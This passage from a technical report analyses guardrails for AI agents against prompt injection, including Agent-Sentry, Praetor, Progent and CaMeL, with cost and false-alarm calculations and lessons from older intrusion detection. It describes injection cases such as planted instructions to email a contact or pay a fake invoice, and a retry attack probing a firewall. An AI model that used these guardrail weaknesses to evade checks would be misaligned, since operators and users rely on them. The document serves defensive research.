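The second condition is also hard to apply to the customer-service agent, because customers make their requests in tickets. Lakera treats user and system messages as trusted, but not tool output. If the operator's software submits a ticket as a user message, an attacker's request for someone else's record counts as a justification. If it submits the ticket as tool output, a genuine customer's request doesn't count. The operator would need to check separately who the customer is, for example against the address on the account.

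### Agent-Sentry's middle category

Agent-Sentry, which Sequeira and Iqbal developed with Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis, has a category for actions that its rules can neither allow nor block. The first version, from March 2026, compared each action with recorded paths, which included the order of the tools and the sources of their arguments. It allowed paths found only in legitimate runs and blocked those found only in attacks. Paths found in both, and paths with no record, went to a language model that judged whether the action fitted the user's request. One legitimate run was enough for a path to be allowed, provided no recorded attack used it.

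This middle category was large and grew with more data. For a banking agent, it contained 48% of traces when the system had learned from half the data and 62% when it had learned from all of it. Attacks often used the same paths as legitimate work, so more traces revealed further overlap.

The May 2026 version has three layers. The first is a trained classifier that scores actions from 0 to 1. A score below 0.33 or above 0.66 is decisive, and one in between marks the action as ambiguous. The classifier scores only actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and not calls that just retrieve information. It uses 17 measurements, including the number of retrievals before the action, the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources, and the number of sensitive arguments missing from the user's request. None of the 17 measures how often the agent has done the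 same thing before.

An ambiguous action goes to the second layer, an allowlist of argument values from legitimate traces. It covers 16 kinds of argument, such as recipients, bank account numbers and user names. It leaves out amounts, one-time passwords, web addresses and free text, because those values are different nearly every time. The layer also checks where a value came from. In one test environment, the user sometimes asks the agent to email a person called Lily, and in other tasks an injected instruction tells it to email her. If her address came from an untrusted source, the action stays ambiguous even though the address is on the list.

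The third layer is a judge, a language model that receives the user's request, the proposed action, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls and short excerpts of the untrusted text. Its instructions set out four questions:

1. What kind of content does each source normally contain?
2. Does any passage give instructions to the AI?
3. Did the argument's value come from such a passage or from the ordinary content?
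4. Does the action serve the user's goal?

The judge then allows or blocks the action. In the March version, it received no retrieved text, so that injected instructions couldn't reach it. Showing it excerpts gives up some of that protection but lets it compare a payment with the bill the user asked the agent to pay.

Sequeira and colleagues also built a version that replaces the trained classifier with hand-defined checks. The table shows how the layers of each version divided the decisions on their new benchmark.

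| Share of decisions | Trained classifier | Hand-defined checks |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 96.1% | 54.0% |
| Allowlist | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| Judge | 3.1% | 31.0% |
| Judge, agent with the lowest share | 1.0% (banking) | 17.2% (banking and daily life) |
| Judge, agent with the highest share | 15.0% (shopping) | 53.2% (GitHub) |

They attribute the difference to the checks' yes-or-no design, which is simpler than a score. The difference would matter a great deal if a person replaced the judge. Sessions in the benchmark contain two actions on average, so an agent with 1,000 sessions a day would send a reviewer about 62 actions a day under the first version and 620 under the second.

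The judge takes about 1.2 seconds per action and can be unreliable. When Sequeira and colleagues had it decide every action alone, with a carefully prepared prompt, it allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With a basic prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. An operator who adds a judge for rare actions therefore has to test its model and prompt, including on injections aimed at the judge.

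The source information also has a weakness, because the model that runs the agent reports where each argument came from. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports, for instance by searching the supposed source for the value, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this only reduces the reliance on the model's account. The same caution applies to the origin field in a review report.

### How many examples does a mined rule need?

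The version with hand-defined checks derives its rules from labelled examples. Eight of its 11 checks raise warnings, such as when an argument comes from a tool that never supplied it before. The other three give confirmations, such as when every sensitive value appears in the user's request. One check alone is too unreliable, so the system looks for combinations of at least two. A combination of warnings becomes a blocking rule if it occurred in at least κ_A attacks and no legitimate actions. A combination of confirmations becomes an allow rule if it occurred in at least κ_B legitimate actions and no attacks. A combination of warnings that occurred in both attacks and legitimate actions makes an action ambiguous, if there are enough examples in total.

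The appendix refers readers to the experimental setup section for the values of the support thresholds κ_A and κ_B, but that section doesn't give them. Elsewhere, Sequeira and colleagues say only that a rule needs "a handful" of examples of each class.

These rules need several examples to take effect, but one counterexample is enough to stop them from taking effect. If a combination of warnings occurred in 50 attacks but also in one export labelled legitimate, it could no longer block an action by itself and would only make the action ambiguous. A reviewer who labels the unexplained export legitimate without reading the ticket could therefore weaken a well-supported rule.

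Some individual checks also learn from one example. One warns if the set of retrievals before an action never occurred in a legitimate run, so a single export labelled legitimate would stop that warning for later exports after the same retrievals. Another warns if the agent skips a retrieval that came before the action in at least 80% of legitimate runs. With only one recorded export, every earlier retrieval has a share of 100%, so the check would treat an incidental lookup as required.

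If no combination matches, the version with hand-defined checks allows the action. A new kind of export could therefore go through without reaching the judge if it set off too few warnings to match a rule. An operator who wants every rare export reviewed has to add that requirement separately.

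## How do false blocks trade against missed attacks?

Raising the support threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. You can plot this trade-off as a curve with one point per threshold.

With the earlier record of 10,000 calls, thresholds of one, two and three block about 0.4%, 0.7% and 1.0% of future legitimate calls. To estimate missed attacks, suppose the operator stages 100 attacks, each of which depends on one particular call. That call is absent from the record for 60 of the attacks, appears once for ten, twice for five, and three or more times for 25.

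| Rule | Legitimate calls blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0% | 100% |
| Threshold of 1 | 0.4% | 40% |
| Threshold of 2 | 0.7% | 30% |
| Threshold of 3 | 1.0% | 25% |
| Block everything | 100% | 0% |

Each increase in the threshold stops fewer additional attacks than the one before. Going from one observation to two blocks another 0.3% of legitimate calls and stops ten more attacks, while going from two to three blocks another 0.3% and stops only five more. If most of the remaining 25 attacks use everyday calls, such as sending an email, no threshold can stop them without also blocking the agent's normal work.

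The two columns are percentages of very different totals. An agent might make 100,000 legitimate calls for every ten attacks, so 0.3% of the legitimate calls is 300 calls, while 10% of the attacks is one attack.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose 10 of an agent's 100,000 calls are attacks, and a rule detects 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of legitimate calls. On average it flags 9.5 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate calls, so only 0.94% of its alarms are real. In general, if r is the share of calls that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

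share of alarms that are real = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if a detector catches 95% of attacks. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that share to 58%. If the detector still caught every intrusion but its false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%.

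For the agent also, reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real far more than detecting more attacks would. If the rule detected every attack, that share would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the rule could flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate calls.

Axelsson expected people to start ignoring a detector once about half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of industrial plant operators, because nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection. Praetor has a related problem because a person decides which blocked calls to add to the rules. If fewer than 1% of blocked calls are attacks, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right more than 99% of the time but will add every blocked attack to the rules.

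The base rate also depends on which calls the rule checks. Suppose all ten attacks try to export records, and only 200 of the legitimate calls are exports. The same rule, applied only to exports, flags 9.5 attacks and two legitimate calls on average, so 83% of its alarms are real. The operator can get far fewer false alarms by strictly checking only the dangerous tools, provided attackers can't do similar damage with the others.

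### How small error rates add up over a task

A rule judges one call at a time, but a user notices whether the whole task runs smoothly. If the rule wrongly blocks a share f of legitimate calls, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a task of n calls is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-block rate of 0.5%, this comes to 9.5% for a task of 20 calls.

| False-block rate per call | Task of 5 calls | Task of 20 calls | Task of 100 calls |
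|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |

To interrupt no more than 1% of 20-call tasks, a rule can wrongly block only about one call in 2,000.

False blocks often come in groups, because one unusual request can lead to several unusual calls. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls in 5,000 tasks and the rule wrongly blocks 500 of them. If the blocks come in groups of five, they interrupt only 100 tasks, or 2%. An operator should therefore measure the share of interrupted tasks instead of calculating it from the rate per call.

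An interrupted task may still succeed, because the agent can try something else after Praetor blocks a call. Allowing retries also gives an attacker more chances. Dang simulated an attacker who could make 100 attempts at each of 1,000 targets and learned only whether Praetor allowed or blocked each attempt. The attacker discovered 88% of the permitted next steps by trying ordinary-looking arguments. Getting a harmful argument accepted was much harder, and the attack succeeded on 1.2% of targets (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 2.1%).

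### When is it worth blocking a call?

The answer depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a particular call is harmful, B the cost of blocking a legitimate call, and L the loss from allowing a harmful one. The expected costs are:

cost of blocking = (1 − p)B

cost of allowing = pL

Allowing the call is cheaper when pL < (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

p < B / (B + L)

Suppose a failed task costs $30 and one task fails for every six blocked calls, as in Dang's test. A false block then costs $5 on average. If a missed attack costs $50, the operator should allow any call with less than a 9.1% chance of being harmful. If a missed attack costs $50,000, the limit drops to about 0.01%.

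These limits change what the operator should do with the alarms in the earlier example, where a flagged call had a 0.94% chance of being an attack.

| | Missed attack costs $50 | Missed attack costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of harm | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| Decision on a flagged call | Allow | Block |
| Cost of about 1,000 false blocks | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Losses prevented by blocking 9.5 attacks | $475 | $475,000 |

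A rule can be worth enforcing even if 99% of its blocks are mistakes, provided the attacks it stops would do enough damage. The same rule would be a poor source of alerts, because a person would have to read about 1,000 false alarms to find nine or ten attacks.

The operator can also use costs to choose a point on the trade-off curve. With ten attacks in 100,000 calls, the curve at the start of this section gives these results:

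| Change | Extra false blocks | Cost at $5 each | Extra attacks stopped | Worthwhile if an attack costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule to threshold of 1 | 400 | $2,000 | 6 | $333 |
| Threshold of 1 to 2 | 300 | $1,500 | 1 | $1,500 |
| Threshold of 2 to 3 | 300 | $1,500 | 0.5 | $3,000 |

If each attack costs $2,000, the best of these thresholds is two. If each costs $50, the operator loses money by enforcing any of them.

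### Why tickets and refunds need different thresholds

Suppose reading the wrong ticket costs at most $50, while a fraudulent refund could cost $50,000 because the tool has no limit on the amount. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next case is harmful is 1/(k + 2) after k checked and harmless cases. Putting this into the cost rule gives:

k > L/B − 1

The operator therefore needs ten harmless ticket readings but 10,000 harmless refunds. The agent reads a ticket in every session, so ten readings take ten sessions. It issues a refund in only 1% of sessions, so 10,000 refunds take about a million sessions.

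If the operator used a threshold of ten for both issuing refunds and reading tickets, the agent would start issuing refunds while the estimated chance of harm was still 1/12, with an expected loss of more than $4,000 per refund. With a threshold of 10,000, the agent couldn't read tickets on its own until somebody had checked 10,000 of them.

Prior knowledge can reduce these numbers, but they still differ widely. Suppose the operator expects one action in a thousand to be harmful, with the confidence that 100 past cases would give. Reading tickets is then acceptable without new observations, while refunds still need 901 harmless cases.

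Reducing the possible loss is usually easier. If the operator limits total refunds to $80 per customer, and an attacker can't get around the limit by using several accounts, the highest acceptable chance of harm rises to 5.9%. With the uniform prior, 16 harmless refunds are then enough. The limit has to cover the total because an attacker could otherwise claim $80 many times.

Asking a person is a third option besides allowing and blocking. If each question costs C and the reviewer catches a share s of harmful calls without rejecting legitimate ones, the expected cost is:

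cost of asking = C + p(1 − s)L

Suppose asking a reviewer about a call costs $1 and a missed attack costs $50,000. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls, asking is the cheapest option when the chance of harm is between about 0.002% and 0.08%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, asking is never the cheapest option, and the chance of harm determines whether allowing or blocking the call costs less.

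### What AgentGuardian's test found

Published tests give rough error rates that operators could use in these calculations. Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. It missed two of 20 violations and blocked eight of 80 legitimate tasks. Both rates are 10%, but the samples are small enough that the true rates are uncertain, especially for missed violations, where the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. The interval for false blocks is 4.4% to 18.8%.

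AgentGuardian missed two violations, both among the only ten used to test the IT support agent. Some violations were also unlike real attacks. The printed examples for the research assistant include an email address with two @ signs and a request for a summary of the year 2028. The examples for the IT agent are closer to what an attacker might try, such as a complaint about a slow computer that also asks the agent to list every user on the network. Abaev and colleagues don't print the two missed violations.

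AgentGuardian interfered with 14 of 80 legitimate tasks (17.5%), including six that it flagged because of the model's own mistakes. When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller, weaker GPT-4o mini, the number of legitimate tasks that failed because of the model's own mistakes rose from six to 37.

The mix of tasks in the test also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. One test run in five was a violation, so 18 of 26 alarms were real, not counting the six caused by the model's mistakes. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.9% of alarms would be real.

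### What Praetor's tests found

Praetor's attack figures come from much larger samples. Dang made 1,000 attempts with each of five kinds of attack in every workflow.

| Workflow | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three structured workflows, without a firewall | 15,000 | 79.0% |
| Three structured workflows, with Praetor | 15,000 | 2.2% |
| Travel planner, with Praetor | 5,000 | 8.6% |
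| Research agent, with Praetor | 5,000 | 12.6% |

The research agent does more varied work, so Praetor has to permit more sequences, which gives an attacker more to use. Attacks on this agent succeeded 18.2% of the time when they planted instructions in data it reads, and 6.8% of the time when they tried to steal data in several steps.

Dang measured false blocks on only 100 legitimate customer-service tasks, two of which failed. Dang reports no false-block rate for the travel planner or the research agent, so an operator can't tell whether Praetor's rules for the research agent are too loose or whether tighter rules would block too much of its work.

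The closest thing to a measured trade-off curve in the paper comes from changing the context width while keeping the support threshold at three.

| Preceding tools considered | Attack success rate | Benign task failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Not reported |
| 2 | 8.5% | Not reported |
| 3 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 7.1% |

Widening the context from one tool to three prevents many attacks. Widening it from three to five lowers the attack success rate by only 0.2 percentage points and raises the failure rate by 5.1 points. If there is one attack for every 1,000 legitimate tasks, then over a million legitimate tasks the five-tool context would cause 51,000 more failures and stop two more attacks. At $30 per failed task, this would be worthwhile only if each successful attack cost more than $765,000.

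The failure rates are less certain than they look in the table. Rates of 3.2% and 7.1% can't be simple proportions of 100 tasks, so they must come from another sample or an average, and Dang doesn't say which. The 95% confidence interval for three tools also extends to 7.0%, almost the 7.1% rate for five.

Dang reports figures only for a support threshold of three, so an operator considering raising it to five has no measurement of how that would change false blocks or missed attacks.

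Dang also added a second firewall, Aegis, which checks each call separately for known signs of attack. With both firewalls, the attack success rate in the structured workflows fell from 2.2% to 0.8%. The paper gives no benign task failure rate for this combination. A call has to pass both firewalls, so the combination blocks every legitimate call that either one blocks.

### Agent-Sentry compared with Progent and CaMeL

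Sequeira and colleagues compared Agent-Sentry with two systems that don't learn from an agent's past behaviour. Progent enforces written rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. CaMeL has one language model plan the task using only the user's request, so text the agent reads later can't change the plan. A separate component then carries out the plan, calling tools only where the plan allows.

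All the figures below come from Agent-Sentry's own developers, who also built the new benchmark. The existing benchmarks are AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| System | New: legitimate runs blocked | New: attacks missed | Existing: legitimate runs blocked | Existing: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 3.6% | 3.2% | 30.9% | 8.8% |
| Agent-Sentry, hand-defined checks | 10.7% | 4.7% | 12.9% | 6.8% |
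| Same checks, tested on their own training data | 0.2% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Progent | 30.8% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 11.6% |
| CaMeL | Not tested | Not tested | 69.0% | 0.7% |

On tasks that Agent-Sentry had not seen in training, none of the three systems, Agent-Sentry (in either version), Progent and CaMeL, beat another on both false blocks and missed attacks. Of Agent-Sentry's two versions, the trained classifier made fewer errors of both kinds on the new benchmark but more of both kinds on the existing ones. Progent missed the fewest attacks on the new benchmark but blocked nearly a third of legitimate runs. On the existing benchmarks, Progent blocked the fewest legitimate runs but missed the most attacks.

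Sequeira and colleagues state that Agent-Sentry beats Progent on both measures on the existing benchmarks, but this claim relies on the row where Agent-Sentry was tested on its own training data. They consider that comparison fair because whoever writes a policy for Progent or CaMeL also knows the test environment. On the new benchmark, they also updated Progent's lists from the legitimate runs, which gave Progent some of the same advantage. Even so, results on training data are weak evidence of how Agent-Sentry would handle new tasks.

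The two also differ very little in legitimate runs blocked, at 4.9% against 6.3%. The overall rates are averages across seven agents, and the shopping agent had only 11 legitimate runs, so a different result in one of those runs would change the average by 1.3 percentage points, almost the whole difference. The existing benchmarks also provided only 544 attacks, about a quarter as many as the new one.

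CaMeL's high rate of blocked runs may be partly due to ordinary mistakes by GPT-4o mini, the model used to run it. Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry and Progent on recorded runs in which the agent had already completed the task, but they had to run CaMeL live because it replaces the agent's normal way of working. CaMeL also took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with about 4 to 5.5 seconds for the others.

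The best system depends on the cost of a missed attack. The next table applies the error rates from the existing benchmarks to 1,000 sessions, one of which contains an attack that would succeed without a defence. A blocked legitimate session costs $5.

| System | Total cost if an attack costs $50 | Total cost if an attack costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | $50 | $50,000 |
| Progent | $320 | $6,110 |
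| Agent-Sentry, hand-defined checks | $650 | $4,040 |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | $1,550 | $5,940 |
| CaMeL | $3,450 | $3,800 |

When missed attacks do little damage, having no defence leads to the smallest loss and CaMeL to the largest. When they do a lot of damage, CaMeL leads to a smaller loss than no defence. Agent-Sentry's hand-defined checks come close to CaMeL in the second column, and the error rates are uncertain enough that either could have the smaller loss. An operator can also use different systems for different agents. CaMeL may be acceptable for an agent that makes large payments but too strict for one that only sorts messages.

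### An error that no frequency threshold can remove

Some users in Agent-Sentry's tests ask the agent to email Lily, the contact mentioned earlier. In another task, the user only asks it to delete a calendar event, but a planted instruction tells it to email her a message written by the attacker. Both emails use the same tool and address.

Sequeira and colleagues use this example to explain why Progent blocked so many legitimate runs on the new benchmark. If Progent's allowlist includes Lily's address, the attack gets through, but if it doesn't, the agent can't send Lily the emails that users want her to receive.

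A support threshold can't separate attacks from legitimate actions if it counts only the tool and the address. Suppose the agent tries to email Lily 100 times, and two of those attempts are attacks. A rule based only on the tool and the address has to allow or block all 100, so it either misses two attacks or blocks 98 legitimate emails. Watching for longer gives the operator a better estimate of the 2% attack rate, but the rule still has to treat every email to Lily the same way.

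Checking a longer sequence of calls won't necessarily help either. If the agent has never emailed anyone after deleting an event, a sequence rule would block the attack. But a user could reasonably ask the agent to cancel a meeting and let Lily know, which would produce the same sequence.

The operator needs information that differs between legitimate requests and attacks, such as whether the user asked for the email. Suppose the user named Lily in 90 of the 98 legitimate requests and in neither of the attacks. The operator can allow those 90 and block the other ten, which leaves eight false blocks and no missed attacks.

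| Rule for 100 emails to Lily | False blocks | Missed attacks | Cost if an attack costs $50 | Cost if an attack costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 0 | 2 | $100 | $100,000 |
| Block all | 98 | 0 | $490 | $490 |
| Allow only if the user named Lily | 8 | 0 | $40 | $40 |

The third rule has the lowest total loss under both weightings of false blocks and missed attacks, because it uses a fact that separates most of the legitimate emails from the attacks. Agent-Sentry uses similar information. In the calendar task, its language-model judge blocks the call because the user's request doesn't mention emailing anyone.

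This kind of check still fails when the user's request and the source of the information both look normal. Sequeira and colleagues give the example of a fake invoice identical to a real one except for the account number. If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the payment matches the request, and the account number comes from the expected part of the document. To catch the fraud, the operator would need to check the account number against a supplier record that the attacker can't change.

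## What does computer security already know about learning normal behaviour?

Computer security researchers were learning rules from recorded behaviour long before anyone deployed AI agents. In one experiment, discarding rare behaviour led to more false alarms without catching more attacks, although AI agents differ in important ways from the programs in that experiment.

### Recording a program's system calls

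To open a file, send data or start another program, a program has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the system calls of the Unix programs sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which prints files. They chose programs with full administrative privileges because these can do the most damage and have a limited range of behaviour. Praetor's design draws on this work.

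Their method notes which calls come one place after a given call, two places after it, and so on up to k places. They illustrate it with k = 3 and this trace:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The method ignores what the calls do and looks only at their order. Here "read" and "getrlimit" both appear directly after "open", so both pairs are normal from then on. Now suppose a new trace has "open" in place of the fourth call. That one change produces four pairs that the record doesn't contain, such as "open" directly after "open". A trace of L calls has this many pairs to check:

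k(L − (k + 1)/2)

For eight calls and k = 3 that is 18, so the new trace has a mismatch rate of 4/18, or 22%.

The method treats a pair of system calls as normal after seeing it once, and doesn't record how often it occurs. For sendmail, Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages that covered as many kinds of normal use as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six calls, only about 1,500 different pairs. Almost all of those pairs appeared within the first 3,000 calls.

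The next table shows what happened when they compared other traces with these records, again with a window of six.

| Trace | Mismatched pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail add text to a protected file | 95 | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflows a memory buffer in sendmail, four runs | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through an old sendmail address that unpacks files | 24 | 0.3% |
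| Attack that makes lpr overwrite a file | 12 | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two mailboxes that forward to each other by mistake | 58 | 1.8% |

Every attack produced mismatches, but so did the forwarding mistake, at a higher rate than two of the successful attacks. An operator who set the alarm threshold low enough to catch those two attacks would also get an alarm for the mistake.

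The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because Forrest and colleagues added a new pair to the record whenever a normal message produced a mismatch. Sendmail's score of zero therefore comes from the same messages that built the record. They had not yet tried the method on a busy mail server. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour both from scripted tests and from people using the programs.

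### What happened when researchers discarded rare sequences

Three years after the first experiment, *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter) compared four ways of learning from the same kind of record. The simplest, stide, stores every distinct sequence of six system calls that appears in the training data. It counts any other sequence as a mismatch and raises an alarm when the last 20 sequences contain enough mismatches.

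A second method, t-stide, tests the idea that rare sequences are suspicious. It works like stide but also counts a sequence as a mismatch if it made up less than 0.001% of the training data. This support threshold is a percentage, so the number of observations it requires grows with the size of the training data. The last column below converts it into a count.

| Program | System calls in the training data | Occurrences a sequence needs |
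|---|---|---|
| sendmail | 2,309,419 | 23 |
| xlock (locks the screen) | 778,661 | 8 |
| named (looks up internet addresses) | 677,340 | 7 |
| lpr at MIT | 568,733 | 6 |
| lpr at the University of New Mexico | 329,154 | 4 |
| The stide program itself | 246,750 | 3 |
| login, ps and inetd | Under 9,000 each | 1 |

For the last three programs, a single occurrence exceeds 0.001% of the data, so the two methods behave identically. Warrender and colleagues measured false alarms only on the other six, where the threshold removed sequences.

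Both methods could detect 96.9% of intrusions on average, and both missed two traces from a tampered login program. But t-stide consistently raised more false alarms than the other methods, with a median rate above one in 100,000 decisions at every alarm setting. Warrender and colleagues concluded that any of the other three methods would be a reasonable choice.

Part of this result follows from the design. Everything that stide counts as a mismatch is also a mismatch for t-stide, so at the same alarm setting t-stide can't catch fewer attacks or raise fewer false alarms than stide. The experiment shows that counting the extra mismatches brought no benefit. The program-by-program results put t-stide at a disadvantage, because they use an alarm setting of four mismatches for t-stide and six for stide, and a lower setting produces more false alarms. The median rates don't have this problem,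 since they cover all the settings.

Warrender and colleagues attribute the false alarms to repetition in programs' behaviour. A long print job consists mostly of alternating reads and writes, and one two-day recording of xlock was largely the same five calls repeated. A few sequences therefore make up most of the data, which makes other normal sequences look negligible.

The same thing can happen to an agent. The customer-service agent made about 1,500 calls in its 500 sessions, so its five refunds are 0.33% of calls and would pass a threshold of 0.1%. If it then spends one session reading 5,000 old tickets, refunds drop to 0.08% of calls and no longer pass. The share of sessions with a refund falls only from 1.00% to 0.998%. This is a reason to count sessions, as Ben Naim does, but Warrender and colleagues didn't test a threshold on sessions.

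### How much does that result say about agents?

The experiment is good evidence that rare behaviour in a clean record is mostly legitimate, so an operator who has verified every session gains little by discarding the unusual ones. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents, because their case differs in three ways.

The attacks in the experiment mostly produced sequences absent from the training data, so stide detected them without a threshold. A threshold can help only when the training data already contains harmful behaviour, and this data contained no attacks.

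A rare action is also more likely to be a mistake when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a conventional program. A programmer wrote even sendmail's rare code paths for some purpose, but an agent may export a record without being asked and for no purpose. This is an argument for requiring some minimum number of observations before an action becomes a permission, or at least for a review.

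At the setting used for the comparison, stide raised an alarm only when it found at least six mismatches within 20 sequences. This worked because the intrusions produced clusters of mismatches. But a harmful tool call can come alone, and a customer-service session of three calls could never contain six mismatches. An operator who wants to stop a single export has to act on the first mismatch, and so loses the protection against false alarms that comes from waiting for a cluster.

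Warrender and colleagues call their comparisons suggestive rather than tests of statistical significance, because adding one more program could have changed the averages. Results differed more between programs than between methods, and they concluded that the choice of what to record matters more than the choice of analysis. For an agent, this suggests that an operator should decide whether to count tools, sequences or arguments before choosing a threshold of three or five observations.

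They also had a rule for when to stop recording. They plotted the number of distinct sequences against the amount of data and stopped once the curve's slope had stayed below one new sequence per ten traces for at least ten traces. They first averaged several versions of the curve, each starting from a different point in the data, because new sequences tend to arrive in bursts.

Meeting this rule didn't guarantee few false alarms. Sendmail had the largest training set, with 4,190 traces, but it and the New Mexico lpr data had the highest false-alarm rates. The New Mexico record covered fifteen months, compared with two weeks for the MIT record. Warrender and colleagues suspect that it produced more false alarms because the network and its users changed during that time.

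### Why organisations seldom used anomaly detection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine learning to find attacks on their networks, despite a great deal of research. Most detectors in use searched for known attacks. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding examples similar to its training data than at recognising something new. They also described several features of intrusion detection that make it harder than tasks such as recommending books.

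In intrusion detection, each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage, whereas a shop loses little by recommending the wrong book. Because attacks are rare, most alarms are false even when the error rate is low. These problems are at least as serious for agents. A network detector usually sends an alert to an analyst, but when a rule blocks a tool call by mistake, the customer is affected directly.

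The mix of applications and the volume of data on a network can also change sharply from hour to hour without any attack, so there may be no stable pattern of normal traffic to learn. How far this applies to agents depends on the agent. Praetor, for example, stopped a smaller share of attacks on the varied research agent than in structured workflows. But an operator has more control over an agent than a company has over how its staff use the network. The operator can make behaviour more predictable by dividing a general assistant into one agent that answers questions and another that issues refunds. Sommer and Paxson recommend keeping a detector's task narrow.

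They call another difficulty the semantic gap. A detector can report that an event is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. The unexplained export has the same gap. The gap is easier to close for an agent, because a tool call has a readable name and arguments, and the log can include the request that led to it. A network analyst may have only an odd pattern of connections. But somebody still has to read the agent's log or label what happened. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels for an agent guardrail. A new rule affects the guardrail's decisions only after it has enough supporting evidence, which comes from feedback on which actions the guardrail should have allowed or refused. A behaviour therefore doesn't gain support just by recurring.

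Finally, Sommer and Paxson found detectors hard to evaluate. Organisations rarely publish real network traffic because it contains private data, so researchers relied on a few old and partly artificial datasets. Agent researchers have newer benchmarks, but those are artificial too, and Agent-Sentry's trained classifier did much worse on benchmarks other than its own. Sommer and Paxson advise researchers to find out why each error happened, as Abaev and colleagues did for AgentGuardian's false blocks.

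### Learned permissions already in use

Administrators have written permissions from recorded behaviour for years. Three common tools do this for Linux programs and cloud accounts, and none requires a behaviour to occur more than once before including it in the permissions.

SELinux is a Linux security system that gives every program and file a label and allows only the combinations listed in its policy. It logs each access it denies, and a tool called audit2allow turns these log entries into rules that would have allowed the access. An administrator can give audit2allow the whole log or only the entries since the last restart. SELinux also has a permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them, so an administrator can collect everything a program needs in one run.

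audit2allow can propose a rule after a single denial, and the rule can be much broader than the access that was denied. Suppose a web server tries to read one file in a user's home folder. The resulting rule refers to labels, so it lets the web server read every file with the same label. audit2allow also can't determine why the access was denied, so it proposes the same rule whether the request was legitimate or came from an attacker who had taken over the web server. The administrator therefore has to read the rules before loading them, and the tool's manual includes a warning about this.

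AppArmor, another Linux system, identifies files by their paths. In its learning mode (also called complain mode), it lets a program do things outside its profile and logs them. The administrator uses the program normally for a while, then runs a tool that prompts for a decision on each new access in the log. The options include allowing the access, denying it, and allowing a broader pattern. For a file such as /tickets/104.txt, the broader pattern might be /tickets/*, which covers everything in the folder. The administrator therefore decides case by case how far to generalise. AppArmor sets no fixed observation window, so the profile covers only what the administrator thought to try.

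The third tool, AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, can use up to 90 days of logged activity by a user or role in a cloud account to write a policy for it. The analyzer lists the actions it found for some services but names only the service for others, so the administrator has to fill in those actions. The policy is a template that also leaves the specific resources blank, and the administrator completes it before attaching it.

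| Tool | Observations needed | Period covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| audit2allow | One denied access | Whatever part of the log the administrator selects | The administrator, before loading the rules |
| AppArmor's learning mode | One logged access | As long as the administrator runs the program | The administrator, for each new access |
| IAM Access Analyzer | One logged action | Up to 90 days | The administrator, before attaching the policy |

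The 90-day limit can exclude legitimate work. If a job runs once a year, a randomly chosen 90-day window has about a 25% chance of containing it. The analyzer also doesn't list individual actions from some detailed logs, such as those for reading stored files, so a role may need permissions that wouldn't be added to its policy however long it was observed.

These tools use the log to save typing and leave a person to judge whether each action is safe, so they are not evidence that one observation proves an action safe. This suits a program that needs a few dozen permissions and changes with each release. It suits agents less well if reviewers have to answer hundreds of questions, because people then approve most of the dangerous requests too, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts found.

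### Mining access rules from sparse logs

A large organisation may have thousands of employees and thousands of resources, too many for anyone to review every combination. Researchers have therefore developed algorithms that derive general rules from access logs. The rules use attributes, such as a person's department and a document's type, so one rule can cover many people and documents.

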